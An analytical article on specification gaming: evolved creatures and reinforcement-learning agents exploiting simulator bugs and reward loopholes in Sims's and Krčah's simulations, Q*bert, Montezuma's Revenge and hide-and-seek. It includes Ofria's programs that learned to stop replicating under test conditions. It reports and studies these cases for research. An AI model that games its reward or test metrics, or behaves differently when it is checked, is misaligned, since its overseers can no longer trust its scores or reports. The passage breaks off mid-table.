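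Feldt came to see the exploit as useful. In a 2002 paper, he proposed a workbench that searches for surprising behaviour in software, so that a developer can check whether it is a fault. Lehman and colleagues credit his experiment with helping to start the field of search-based software engineering.

### Robots that walked up walls

The video game NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), released in 2005, lets a player train robots that evolve while the game runs. Players place walls around the robots to teach them to get around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that, during development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls and over the top.

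The cause was a little-known bug in Torque, the game engine the team had used to build NERO. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

The wiggle evolved consistently, so it can't have depended on one very lucky robot. The walls also made it more useful, because a robot that could climb them had a shorter route than one that had to go around. The training exercise meant to teach navigation therefore also rewarded exploiting the bug.

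### Towers and poles that obeyed the physics

Some of the same creatures scored well without exploiting any error in the simulator. When Sims first tried to evolve walking, he rewarded average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. This produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over instead of walking. Some added a somersault to travel further.

Falling over is ordinary physics, and the creatures had the energy for it because they began each trial standing up. When a uniform pole of height H topples around its foot, its centre moves H/2 sideways, which over ten seconds is an average speed of H/20. A 2-metre pole therefore scores 0.1 metres per second, and a 20-metre pole scores 1 metre per second. Every increase in height raises the score, so the exploit could evolve through small improvements, without legs or coordinated movement.

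Sims fixed the falling towers by changing the test, because a better integrator would only have simulated the fall more accurately. Before scoring began, he ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled as low as it would go. This removed the stored energy whatever the creature's shape, and the creatures that evolved afterwards shuffled, hobbled, crawled or hopped. He also scored swimming by the greatest distance from the start, so that swimming in circles earned little, and gave more weight to speed late in the trial, so that a single push at the start was not enough.

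Krčah built on Sims's work, using a different simulator. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) describes a method that evolves bodies and controllers together, starting with minimal structures and letting them grow. In the jumping experiments that Lehman and colleagues recount, he first rewarded creatures for the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced a tall tower that scored well while standing still.

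Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because its foot stayed on the ground. But some of the new creatures, extremely tall with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. Such a creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and its foot swung up. The heavy head supplied energy as it fell, and lifting the light pole took little of it. A 70-centimetre pole that turns upside down raises its foot by about 70 centimetres, ten times the height of the earlier jumps.

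Both of Krčah's exploits were reward loopholes, and the second arose from his fix for the first, which still relied on the block at the bottom staying there. Measuring the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment would have prevented both, because a standing tower and a somersaulting pole always have some part near the ground. Sims had scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part. He probably meant the lowest part at each moment, although his wording also allows Krčah's version.

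### Repairs that produced another exploit

Correcting a simulator can also expose a second fault. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules known as buckyballs. The fitness function was the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point, where the model assigned them a very low energy. The physicists changed the model to forbid this. The next run also produced excellent scores by breaking another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

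The model had probably worked for them because they used it on arrangements that could exist. Forbidding one impossible arrangement did not prevent the search from finding others. Sims's new integrator was a broader fix because it reduced the energy error in every fast motion, including those no creature had tried yet.

The longest series of repairs in the anthology comes from an experiment without simulated physics. Charles Ofria wanted to isolate the effects of mutation in small self-copying programs, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

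Ofria gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster in the main environment. Ofria's third method worked: he dropped the separate test, tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment, and deleted any program as soon as it would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

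## The Q*bert scoring bug found by an evolution strategy

Most published accounts of evolved creatures and machines are recollections, with few figures on how much search each exploit took. A 2018 experiment at the University of Freiburg is better documented. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained neural networks to play the Atari 2600 version of Q\*bert, and one network scored nearly a million points by triggering an undocumented bug. The researchers published their settings, the running time and the scores of separate runs, so it is possible to examine how much the discovery depended on luck.

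In Q\*bert, the player hops diagonally around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the player completes the level by changing every cube to the target colour. According to *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), the player starts at the top with three lives and has five actions (the four diagonal hops and staying still). The player normally loses a life by falling off the pyramid or touching a purple enemy. One enemy, a snake called Coily, chases the player. The player scores often, and *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists Q\*bert among the games with dense reward.

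### The evolution strategy and its budget

The Freiburg researchers came across the bug while testing whether a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could match OpenAI's more specialized one on eight Atari games.

The network has about 1.7 million parameters. It receives the four most recent screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and chooses an action once every four frames. It always takes the action with the highest output, so it repeats the same actions whenever it receives the same sequence of screens. Each training iteration runs 798 noisy copies of the network for one episode each, then shifts the network's parameters by a weighted average of the noise from the 50 best copies.

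The copy in rank i gets the weight

wᵢ = (ln 50.5 − ln i) / Σⱼ (ln 50.5 − ln j),

where j runs from 1 to 50. The best copy therefore gets 8.2% of the total weight, the tenth gets 3.4% and the fiftieth gets 0.02%, however large the gaps between their scores.

Each run used 400 processors for ten hours, and the researchers made three runs per game with each strategy. They saved every network after two hours, or after a billion frames if that came sooner. An episode covered all the player's lives and could last up to 25,000 steps. Each episode began with up to 30 steps in which the network did nothing, so that the starts varied a little.

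Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't report the number of episodes, but a rough estimate is one to a few million per run. They write that the time limit allowed "up to thousands" of iterations. At 798 episodes each, 1,000 iterations come to about 800,000 episodes and 5,000 to about 4 million. This seems plausible given the hardware, since 1,000 iterations would have left each processor 36 seconds for its two episodes, and 5,000 about seven seconds. The true figure for Q\*bert could be lower, because an episode that used a repeatable exploit would have lasted until the step limit and slowed the run.

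### Luring Coily off the pyramid

In one of the two exploits, the network first collected some points in the ordinary way. It then stopped completing the level and waited for Coily to come close. When the network hopped off the edge, Coily followed and died, which earned points. The network then repeated this.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues gave two different explanations of why the repeated falls didn't end the game. In their February 2018 preprint, they wrote that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points from Coily's death to gain a new one. In the conference version, published later that year, they wrote that the game, for a reason they didn't know, does not count the fall as a lost life, and they called this a known bug.

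If the points earned back the lost life, the network had found a reward loophole, much like the circling boat in CoastRunners, but if the game fails to count the death, as the correction says, the network exploited an implementation bug. The correction is more likely to be right, since players describe the same thing. The Atari Compendium, a catalogue of Atari games and their bugs, reports that when Coily is chasing closely, a player can jump off the top of the pyramid to the right without losing a life, and can score more than 100,000 on the first pyramid this way. It lists the network's version separately as a similar glitch, in which the player jumps off to the left from a cube just below the top. In a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), a player called FujiSkunk described the jump from the top cube and said that it worked every time.

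Neither version of the paper identifies the run that produced this behaviour. It may not be one of the three runs in the main results, because the researchers also did three runs at each of several other settings, keeping between 10 and 400 copies instead of 50. The middle of the three main runs scored about 16,700, which is less than one point per step over a full-length episode. That looks too low for a network that killed Coily repeatedly until time ran out, though the loop might have ended early.

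### The pyramid that kept blinking

The other exploit earned far more points. The network completed the first level, but the game didn't move on to the next one. The cubes started to blink, the network kept hopping between them, seemingly at random, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the episode reached its step limit.

This could have been a fault in the emulator rather than in the game. One player suggested this in a forum thread started by LS650 (2018), because other imitations of the console were known to behave incorrectly. In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who had worked on the original arcade game, said the behaviour didn't look right and doubted that the arcade version would show it. But he said he didn't know the Atari version's code, so his comment doesn't show whether the fault was in that code or in the emulator.

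In late March 2018, a user called gsampson35 reported in mckafka99's thread that he had reproduced the glitch on his own console by copying the network's moves, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving. In the conference version of their paper, Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention a reproduction on the original console. The bug is therefore in the game's own code, not the emulator's.

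The pause appears to be essential. According to the Atari Compendium, if a player repeats the moves without it, a red Coily appears and the next round begins normally. With the pause, the player can stay on the blinking pyramid and keep scoring. Jumping onto the remaining disc at the lower left returns the game to normal play.

Human players had found the trick of luring Coily and may have found the blinking pyramid too, although the BBC reported that no human was believed to have found either. A player in LS650's thread remembered seeing the blinking pyramid once on a real console without knowing how he had triggered it. FujiSkunk remembered triggering it often enough to be sure it was a bug. He used to pull on the joystick during the end-of-level bonus to start moving as soon as the next level began. He thought Coily had always been on the board when the glitch appeared. He usually fell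 off the pyramid before he could use the glitch.

People posted these memories after seeing the news, so they may not be accurate. If they are accurate, the glitch is not extremely rare for players who can finish a level and are impatient to start the next one, but an untrained network seldom finishes a level.

### A theory of the cause

The only detailed explanation comes from a hobbyist called ChildOfCv, who posted it in LS650's thread in July 2020. He called it a theory and had not tested it by inspecting the console's memory during the glitch.

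According to his post, the game stores the horizontal positions of the falling objects in a list, with one entry per row. The next location in memory holds the timer that counts down the bonus at the end of a level. The glitch would then happen in four steps.

1. A counter controls Coily's movement. When it reaches 7, the game picks the next cube for Coily, and when it reaches 0, Coily moves there.
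2. Completing the level sets the counter to 32, which makes Coily pause. If the counter had already passed 7, it will pass 7 again on the way down, so the game picks a second move on top of the first.
3. The network finished the level in the bottom row with Coily just above it. A double move would put Coily one row below the pyramid.
4. The game would then write Coily's horizontal position past the end of the list, into the location that holds the timer. It would keep overwriting the timer, which would never reach zero, so the level would never end.

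The theory fits FujiSkunk's recollection that Coily had to be present and that the glitch began during the bonus countdown. If the game pays out the bonus as the timer runs, the theory also suggests where the points came from. But it doesn't explain why the player has to pause before moving. Someone could test it by recording the console's memory during the glitch and checking whether Coily's position keeps appearing in the location that holds the timer.

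### One network, 30 starts

After training, the researchers evaluated each network in 30 episodes. The network that found the blinking pyramid averaged 263,242 points, but it used the exploit in only some episodes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote in the preprint that 22 of the 30 evaluations gave a low score. In the instructions for *meta_pop*, a public copy of the experiment's code, liorfuks likewise writes that the bug appeared in 8 of 30 runs and tells users to rerun the network until it appears.

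These figures agree with the average. Let H be the typical score when the exploit worked and L the typical score when it didn't. Then

(8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242.

The results table also gives a spread of 433,050, which appears to be the standard deviation. If the scores within each group were similar, the standard deviation would be (H − L) × √(8 × 22) / 30, or about 0.442 (H − L). This gives H − L ≈ 979,000, so H ≈ 981,000 and L ≈ 2,000. This H matches the preprint's "close to 1 million". L is much less certain, because a small error in H − L would shift it by a few thousand points.

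The network with the highest average score therefore played poorly in most episodes. The middle run of the same strategy scored about 16,675 nearly every time. If the researchers had ranked the runs by median score instead of mean, the run that exploited the bug would almost certainly have ranked below that middle run.

Waiting a few steps at the start mattered much less for most of the other Q\*bert networks. For nine of the table's twelve averages, which cover the two strategies at the two training times, all 30 evaluations gave the same score. Those networks presumably made the same moves each time after the wait. The blinking-pyramid exploit needs a move at the right moment after the level ends, so a small difference in timing could easily make it fail. Sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action, would have disturbed the timing much more.

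Training also gave the strategy only a noisy measure of reliability, because each copy played just one episode per iteration. If a quarter of the 798 copies triggered the bug in an iteration, that would be about 200 copies, more than enough to fill all 50 top places. A copy that triggers the bug from half of all starts is twice as likely to be among those 200 as one that triggers it from a quarter of them, but when both succeed, their scores are about the same. Playing several episodes per copy would distinguish them better but would allow fewer iterations in ten hours.

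### Three runs with very different scores

The table shows the average score of each of the three runs for each strategy. The scores for OpenAI's method come from a reimplementation by Chrabaszcz and colleagues. They sorted the runs by score separately at each training time, so the same column can show different runs at the shorter and full training times.

| Strategy and training time | Highest run | Middle run | Lowest run |
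|---|---|---|---|
| Freiburg, shorter | 8,000 | 6,625 | 5,850 |
| Freiburg, full | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
| OpenAI's, shorter | 8,275 | 1,400 | 1,250 |
| OpenAI's, full | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |

None of the networks saved at the shorter time scored nearly enough to have used the blinking pyramid. This suggests that the extra training mattered, but a discovery at a random moment would also have had at least an 80% chance of coming after that point, because at least 80% of the training time did.

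At least one Freiburg run's average score fell with more training, since the lowest average after the full training time is below all three averages after the shorter time. The scores behind that lowest average varied so much from start to start (a standard deviation of 4,094) that the drop could be due to luck in the evaluation.

The difference between the two strategies is even weaker evidence, because only one of the six fully trained networks used the bug. If the strategies were equally likely to find it, there was a 50% chance that the one success would come from the Freiburg strategy. The original OpenAI experiment, which used shorter training, reported just 147.5 points on Q\*bert, far below even the worst run of the reimplementation. The Freiburg researchers think such differences come mainly from episode length, because OpenAI's program adjusted the maximum length during training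 and theirs did not.

### Why one run found the blinking pyramid

Chance alone could explain the result. One of three runs ended up using the bug, so the 95% confidence interval for the probability that a run does so is about 1% to 91%. The strategy's results also varied widely between runs in Pong, where no bug was involved. After full training, one run won every game 21–0, another won by an average of 11 points, and the third lost by an average of about 10.

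Under the constant-p formula, a one-in-three chance of finding the bug in a million episodes would correspond to a p of about 1 in 2.5 million. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because p must have changed a great deal during training. A network that can't finish the first level has no chance of triggering the bug. Even once it finishes the level regularly, it has to do so with Coily in the right place and then move at the right time. If this happened in, say, one episode in 100,000, the 798 copies would hit the bug about once every 125 iterations. The dense rewards for changing cubes probably helped by teaching the network to reach the end of the level, where the bug occurs.

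Hitting the bug once may not have been enough for a run to learn to exploit it, however. If a single copy triggers the bug, that copy takes first place and gets 8.2% of the weight. With 1.7 million parameters, the noise in different copies is nearly unrelated, so the update moves the network only about 8% of the way towards that copy. The next 798 copies start from there, and perhaps none of them triggers the bug. The researchers didn't report how often copies hit the bug during training, so the other two runs may never have found it, or may have found it and lost it again.

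A run could also have settled on luring Coily. Chrabaszcz and colleagues observed that both strategies often stayed for a long time at a local optimum, a way of playing that no small change improves. Luring Coily would be especially hard to leave because it can go on indefinitely on the first pyramid, and a network that keeps doing it never completes the level and so never makes the pyramid blink. Whether this happened in any of the runs is conjecture.

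*Trial without Error* (2017) describes a similar exploit in another Atari game, Road Runner. Reinforcement-learning agents learn to die at a precise moment so that they repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. Going to the second level lowers their score until they learn to play it well, which takes a long time, though a human player would see that the practice was worthwhile.

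The length of the episodes may also have mattered. *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games*, a later Freiburg paper by Fuks, Awad and colleagues, started with short episodes and lengthened them during training. This improved the average score across nine games but lowered it in Space Invaders. After two hours of training, the episodes were still too short for the networks to reach the mothership, a high-scoring target that appears later in the game. A short limit in Q\*bert could likewise have ended episodes before any network completed the first level. The 2018 experiment allowed 25,000 steps from the outset, which made the bug easier to reach and gave a network that found it enough time to collect almost a million points.

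### Whether reward clipping would have prevented it

Many reinforcement-learning programs for Atari clip rewards, turning every gain into +1 and every loss into −1 whatever its size. This lets the same settings work on games with very different scoring. The Freiburg experiment used the games' actual points, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues think this drew their networks towards large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. In Space Invaders, the best network hit the mothership every time. In Alien, the network picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where the enemies appear and killed them for points, but it couldn't detect when the invincibility ran out.

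Clipping would probably not have removed the incentive to use the blinking pyramid. All the Q\*bert scores that were identical across starts are multiples of 25, so the smallest reward seems to be 25 points. A score of 16,675 then contains at most 667 rewards, and clipping would reduce it to 667 or less. The blinking pyramid yielded about 981,000 points, which would still give the higher score after clipping unless the game awarded them in increments averaging more than about 1,470. Only the order of the scores counts, so even a slightly higher score would preserve the incentive.

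Clipping could have had more effect on whether a network learned to lure Coily. With clipped rewards, killing Coily earns the same as changing one cube but takes longer. A network would then gain more in the short run from changing cubes, and might be less likely to learn to lure Coily before it had learned to finish a level. If so, clipping would have made the larger exploit easier to reach by discouraging the smaller one. Nobody appears to have tested this on Q\*bert.

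### Later agents and high scores

The later paper by Fuks and colleagues used the same basic strategy and network, with five runs per setting instead of three, but it can't show whether the bug recurs because it didn't include Q\*bert. Its nine games were the other seven from 2018, plus Bank Heist and Phoenix. The paper confirms that networks trained with this strategy tend to be brittle. For instance, some scored well at Pong but couldn't reliably hit easy balls.

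There also appears to be no published report of a later Atari agent using either Q\*bert bug. Such an agent may well exist, since benchmark papers usually give one score per game and few describe how the agent earned it. A very high score on Q\*bert could come from the blinking pyramid, from luring Coily or from completing many levels.

A score can also understate how well an agent plays. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) found that in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender, the emulator returns a reward of minus one million when the score reaches a million, which resets the total to zero. An agent that played Asterix almost perfectly could therefore finish with a lower reported score than a weaker agent.

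## The Montezuma's Revenge agent that used an emulator flaw

The frequent points in Q\*bert probably helped the network reach the end of the level, where the bug was. Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari 2600 game, awards points less often. The player searches a pyramid of 24 rooms for keys and jewels while avoiding traps and enemies, and scores nothing before reaching the first key.

In 2018 Richard Chen and Tim Salimans of OpenAI trained an agent that played Montezuma's Revenge for about 12 minutes and outscored the human recording it had learned from. The agent used a key that had reappeared, which OpenAI described as a flaw in the emulator. The reappearance probably wasn't an emulator flaw, but the training method helps explain how the agent found something its makers didn't know about.

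### The cost of waiting for a lucky sequence

According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, to reach the first key the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder.

Suppose a reward requires n correct actions in a row, and only one of A possible actions is correct at each step. An agent that acts at random gets all n right with probability (1/A)ⁿ, so it needs Aⁿ episodes on average to get the first reward. With four actions and ten steps, that is 4¹⁰, or about a million episodes. With twelve steps, it is almost 17 million. If every correct action earned a point, as hitting each target did in CoastRunners, the agent could learn the steps one at a time, in about four tries each, or 40 in all.

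The real game is easier, because many sequences of actions lead to the key. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, express the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of passing each of five obstacles. If each chance were one in ten, the product would be one in 100,000. They put the actual rate at about one reward in half a million random steps.

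DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, still scored 0 after 200 million frames. That is 50 million steps at the usual four frames per step, in which an agent acting entirely at random would be expected to collect the key about 100 times. But DQN acts at random only part of the time. The rest of the time it takes the action it rates highest, and before the first reward those ratings contain no information about where the key is.

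### Starting near the end of a demonstration

Salimans and Chen avoided the long search by starting episodes in the middle of a game. An emulator can save its complete internal state and load it again later, which researchers call a reset.

1. Record one human game and save states along the way.
2. Start the agent's episodes near the end of the recording and train it with PPO to maximize the game's score.
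3. When at least 20% of episodes equal or beat the human's score from that point on, move the start a little earlier.
4. Repeat until the agent plays from the beginning.

The agent might first start right in front of the first key, where one jump earns the reward. Once it can do that, it starts halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, and so on. Each new start adds only a few unfamiliar moves before a stretch the agent can already play. In the idealized example, the agent has to find one right action from each of n starts, which takes about A × n episodes instead of Aⁿ, or 40 instead of a million.

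The agent earns nothing for copying the human's actions. It can leave the recorded route whenever another route scores at least as well.

Salimans and Chen tested how training time grows in a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. The agent moves along a row of N states. One of its two actions takes it forward, and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end, and what the agent learns in one state doesn't help in any other. They counted the steps that a standard policy-gradient method needed to solve the problem with 95% probability, averaging over 20 random seeds. From the ordinary start, the number grew exponentially with N, in line with the estimate of 2ᴺ tries, but with resets it grew with N².

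OpenAI had claimed linear growth in its earlier *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018). Both claims are understandable because, in the idealized calculation, the number of episodes grows linearly, but episodes get longer as the start moves back, so the number of steps grows quadratically.

### The run that scored 74,500

Salimans and Chen recorded their demonstration with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The demonstration scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes, less than a tenth of the best scores by expert players. They then trained the agent on 128 graphics processors for two weeks, with 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel. Training took about 50 billion frames, or at least 26 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second.

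The agent scored 74,500. Salimans and Chen attribute the extra 3,000 points to diamonds it picked up. They mention the reappearing key separately and don't attribute a specific number of points to it.

The result came from one successful run. OpenAI's notes to the code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), mention that other runs failed to converge and that the successful one had to be restarted from a checkpoint halfway through. Training cost too much for Salimans and Chen to measure how consistent the results were, so nobody knows how often another run would have learned to use the key.

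### Whether the returning key is a flaw

According to OpenAI, the agent exploited what the notes to the code call "a flaw in the emulator" to make a key reappear at minute 4:25 of a video, which did not happen in the demonstration. The video runs at double speed, so the key reappeared nearly nine minutes into the game.

In their paper, Salimans and Chen instead call the key's return "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". The key came back after enough time had passed, which let the agent take a different route from the human's. Salimans and Chen don't mention testing a real console or inspecting the game's code.

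Later work supports the paper's version. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, report that the key in the first room returns after a sufficiently long wait, and they call this a feature, not a bug. The key's return is presumably deliberate, because certain levels require the key several times and a player sometimes has to wait for it.

The case therefore doesn't belong with the implementation bugs. It may not be an exploit, because collecting keys and advancing is what the player is supposed to do. The behaviour of Mhammedi and Cohan's best agents is closer to an exploit. They sometimes walk back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the key returns, which can finish a level sooner than fetching keys from distant rooms.

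### How resets brought the agent to the key

To benefit from the returning key, a player has to take it once, survive for several minutes and come back. An agent that explores at random from the beginning seldom gets even the first key. As a made-up example, suppose the whole route takes 60 exact moves, with four possible actions at each. Random play would need about 4⁶⁰ episodes, a number with 37 digits. If the agent starts from a saved state five moves from the end, it needs about 1,000 episodes.

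A saved state also contains the game's internal clocks, so an episode that starts eight minutes into the recording has eight minutes of waiting already done. The agent may then need only a short detour to find the key. Training on score allows that detour to become more common, whereas rewarding the agent for imitating the human would have discouraged it.

The agent could also have found the key later in training, by starting from an earlier point and surviving until the key returned. Salimans and Chen don't report when it first used the key. Either way, it needed the resets to learn to play that far. They ran no comparison without resets on Montezuma's Revenge, so the evidence that the agent needed them comes from the toy problem and the failure of methods such as DQN.

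### Sticky actions and exact timing

Atari games are deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game. An agent can therefore score well by memorizing a sequence of actions. To prevent this, researchers often test with sticky actions. At every frame, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of using the agent's new one.

Salimans and Chen's agent averaged about 10,000 points under sticky actions, and 8,400 when they instead replaced 1% of its actions with random ones, each held for four steps. Making the agent wait for up to 30 steps at the start had little effect on its performance, and it still reached the demonstration's score in most games. They say, without giving figures, that such disturbances also lower human players' scores, but by less than the agent's.

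Replacing even 1% of actions with random ones can seriously disrupt a long game. Twelve minutes of play is 43,200 frames, or 10,800 decisions if the agent decides every four frames, so a full game would contain about 100 random actions. If each had a 3% chance of ruining the game, about 95% of games would be ruined.

Sticky actions delay a change of action by at least one frame with probability 0.25, at least two frames with probability 0.25², and at least three with probability 0.25³. The table gives the chance of completing a sequence of well-timed changes, depending on how late each one can be without failing.

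| Changes of action in the sequence | None may be late | Each may be one frame late | Each may be two frames late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 52% | 85% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 28% | 73% |

An exploit that needs 20 frame-perfect changes would have almost no effect on the scores, while one that tolerates a two-frame delay would still work most of the time. The blinking pyramid exploit in Q\*bert failed from most starts, so it probably needs precise timing.

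Sticky actions don't prevent the returning key trick, because it depends on minutes of waiting. Mhammedi and Cohan tested their agents with sticky actions, and some of the best still used the key. Their highest-scoring run averaged 263,111 points. The drop to 10,000 in Salimans and Chen's test is therefore more likely to reflect fragile play in the rest of the game than a fragile key trick, since a single mistimed jump over a skull is enough to lose a life.

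### Go-Explore and the treasure room

Go-Explore, an algorithm from Uber AI Labs, also starts from saved states but finds them without a human demonstration. It builds an archive of the places it has reached (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, *Go-Explore*, 2019). It shrinks each screen image to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey, and counts images that then look the same as a single place, called a cell. It repeatedly picks a cell, favouring those it has visited less, loads the saved state and takes 100 random actions, most of which repeat the previous one. It saves any new cell it reaches. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old route.

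This avoids the Aⁿ problem as long as the search can recognize progress. If one of four actions is right at each step and the search makes 32 random tries from each saved state, the chance that all 32 miss is 0.75³², or about one in 10,000. Ten steps then take 320 tries, and about one search in 1,000 fails. Random play from the start would need about a million episodes.

Go-Explore completed the first level in 57 of 100 runs of 1.2 billion frames each. It also found a bug that players already knew as the "treasure room curse". The treasure room is the last room of a level, and the game normally moves the player on after a while. A specific sequence of actions prevents this, and gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing for the player to collect indefinitely.

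In 51 of the 57 successful runs, the highest-scoring route used this bug, which is much stronger evidence than the single Q\*bert run. Saved states help to explain why the search found the bug so often. Once it has a saved state in the treasure room, it can repeatedly try random actions there without replaying the level. It only has to trigger the bug once, because it then keeps the higher-scoring route.

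A second version of Go-Explore could read the player's position, room, level and keys from the screen. For each level a cell was behind the highest level reached, this version was ten times less likely to restart from it. None of its highest-scoring routes used the bug, although the game and its scoring were the same. The two versions also grouped screens into cells differently, so the choice of restart points may not fully explain the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that an exploit's success can depend heavily on where the search restarts.

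For the version without this knowledge, the researchers removed the bug by hand. A player under the curse can't leave the level, so they discarded every route that ended below the highest level in the archive. They used the remaining routes as demonstrations for Salimans and Chen's method, which trained a neural network to play under random waits and sticky actions. Each network trained on ten demonstrations, because training from a single one had succeeded in only 40% of attempts. The networks averaged 43,763 points.

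### The dispute over determinism

Uber announced Go-Explore in November 2018, before the paper was ready. The announcement, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018), reported an average of 469,209 points with the extra information and 35,410 without it. Alex Irpan, a reinforcement-learning researcher, published a critique the same day.

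One of Irpan's objections was that Uber's agents had faced only random waits at the start, while the earlier record they were compared with came from a test that also used sticky actions. He thought this would be easy to fix, and was more concerned that the search relied on resets or on a deterministic game, which gave it a large advantage over methods that had neither. In his view, Uber had solved a different problem from the one researchers had hoped to see solved.

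Irpan also doubted that a solution found without noise could always be made robust afterwards. In his example, an archer can aim at a tiny target worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. Without wind, the tiny target is the better choice, so a search run without wind would select it for the next stage of training. In strong wind, the archer might hit the tiny target 20% of the time and the wide one 90% of the time (these percentages are invented). The averages would then be 20 and 45 points, making the wide target better.

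Stanley and Clune answered in two notes that December. They wrote that they hadn't known about the shift to sticky actions and accepted that tests should include randomness. Under sticky actions, their existing networks averaged 19,540 points without the extra information and 72,543 with it. Retraining with sticky actions raised those averages to 33,836 and 281,264.

They argued that engineers who have a simulator and only need a reliable final policy should be free to use deterministic search during training. They agreed that training should include randomness for systems that have to learn in the real world, and they proposed separate benchmarks for the two situations. They also acknowledged that another method still held the record for training with randomness throughout.

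The retrained scores settle the objection about the test but not Irpan's archery argument, and Ecoffet and colleagues concede a version of that argument in their 2019 paper. Their example is an agent that has to cross a busy highway. In a deterministic simulator, the search will eventually find a gap in the traffic that is there every time, and it will choose that route over a longer one across a bridge. No policy can cross the road reliably once the traffic varies. They suggest retraining on more of the routes, including some that use the bridge, or training with randomness from the start.

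*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) followed the second suggestion. It adds a version of Go-Explore that returns to cells using a learned policy instead of loading a saved state, and can handle randomness throughout training.

Training with noise after the search should remove exploits that work only with frame-perfect timing, because the network can't reproduce them often enough to match the demonstration. Exploits that tolerate small delays should remain. Ecoffet and colleagues removed the treasure-room routes before this stage, so their results don't show whether the bug would have survived it.

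### A bug that turned up despite sticky actions

Mhammedi and Cohan's search used sticky actions from the beginning and still found an undocumented bug. Their method runs groups of copies of the game, all taking mostly random actions. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with the surviving copy that has the most points, and it breaks ties in favour of unfamiliar screens. When they dropped this preference and chose among the survivors at random, the search didn't complete the first level.

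The bug is in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a rolling skull. If the player jumps left from the rope and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room keeps reappearing, so the player can fetch it and repeat the jump forever. A search that favours the highest score would stay in that loop and never finish the level.

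To keep the search moving, Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a check that runs whenever the game awards points. It compares part of the screen with stored images of the middle room and looks for the sudden movement of a jump from the rope. If it finds both, the program treats the copy as dead. When testing the finished agents, they also discarded any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, to guard against the treasure room curse. They don't report how often they discarded a game.

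Sticky actions offer little protection at the search stage because a saved state preserves a lucky result. If a jump works only once in 50 tries, the program can save the game right after the successful try and continue from there. The agent doesn't have to be able to repeat the jump until later, when it plays the whole game without resets.

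## The hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes

In all the cases so far, the game or simulator stayed the same during training unless the researchers repaired it, so an exploit that worked at the end would also have worked at the start. In 2019 OpenAI trained two teams of agents against each other at hide-and-seek, so how well a strategy worked depended on what the other team had learned. After 380 million episodes, the seekers began to climb onto boxes and ride them to the hiders' shelters.

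### The rules and the training

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe the experiment in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research, computes the motion. Each agent is a sphere that can push itself along the floor, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

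An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move and no agent earns a reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders get −1 if a seeker can see any of them and +1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. No agent earns a reward just for moving a box or climbing a ramp.

The agents learned by self-play, practising against opponents that were also learning. They all used the same neural network, which had 1.6 million parameters. OpenAI trained it with PPO, the policy-gradient method also used to train the Montezuma's Revenge agent. Whenever the network got better at seeking, the hiders faced stronger opponents, and vice versa.

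### Six strategies in 458 million episodes

The table gives the approximate number of episodes before each strategy appeared. The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), and the others from Baker and colleagues' paper. Multiplying by 240 gives the number of steps.

| Strategy | Episodes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
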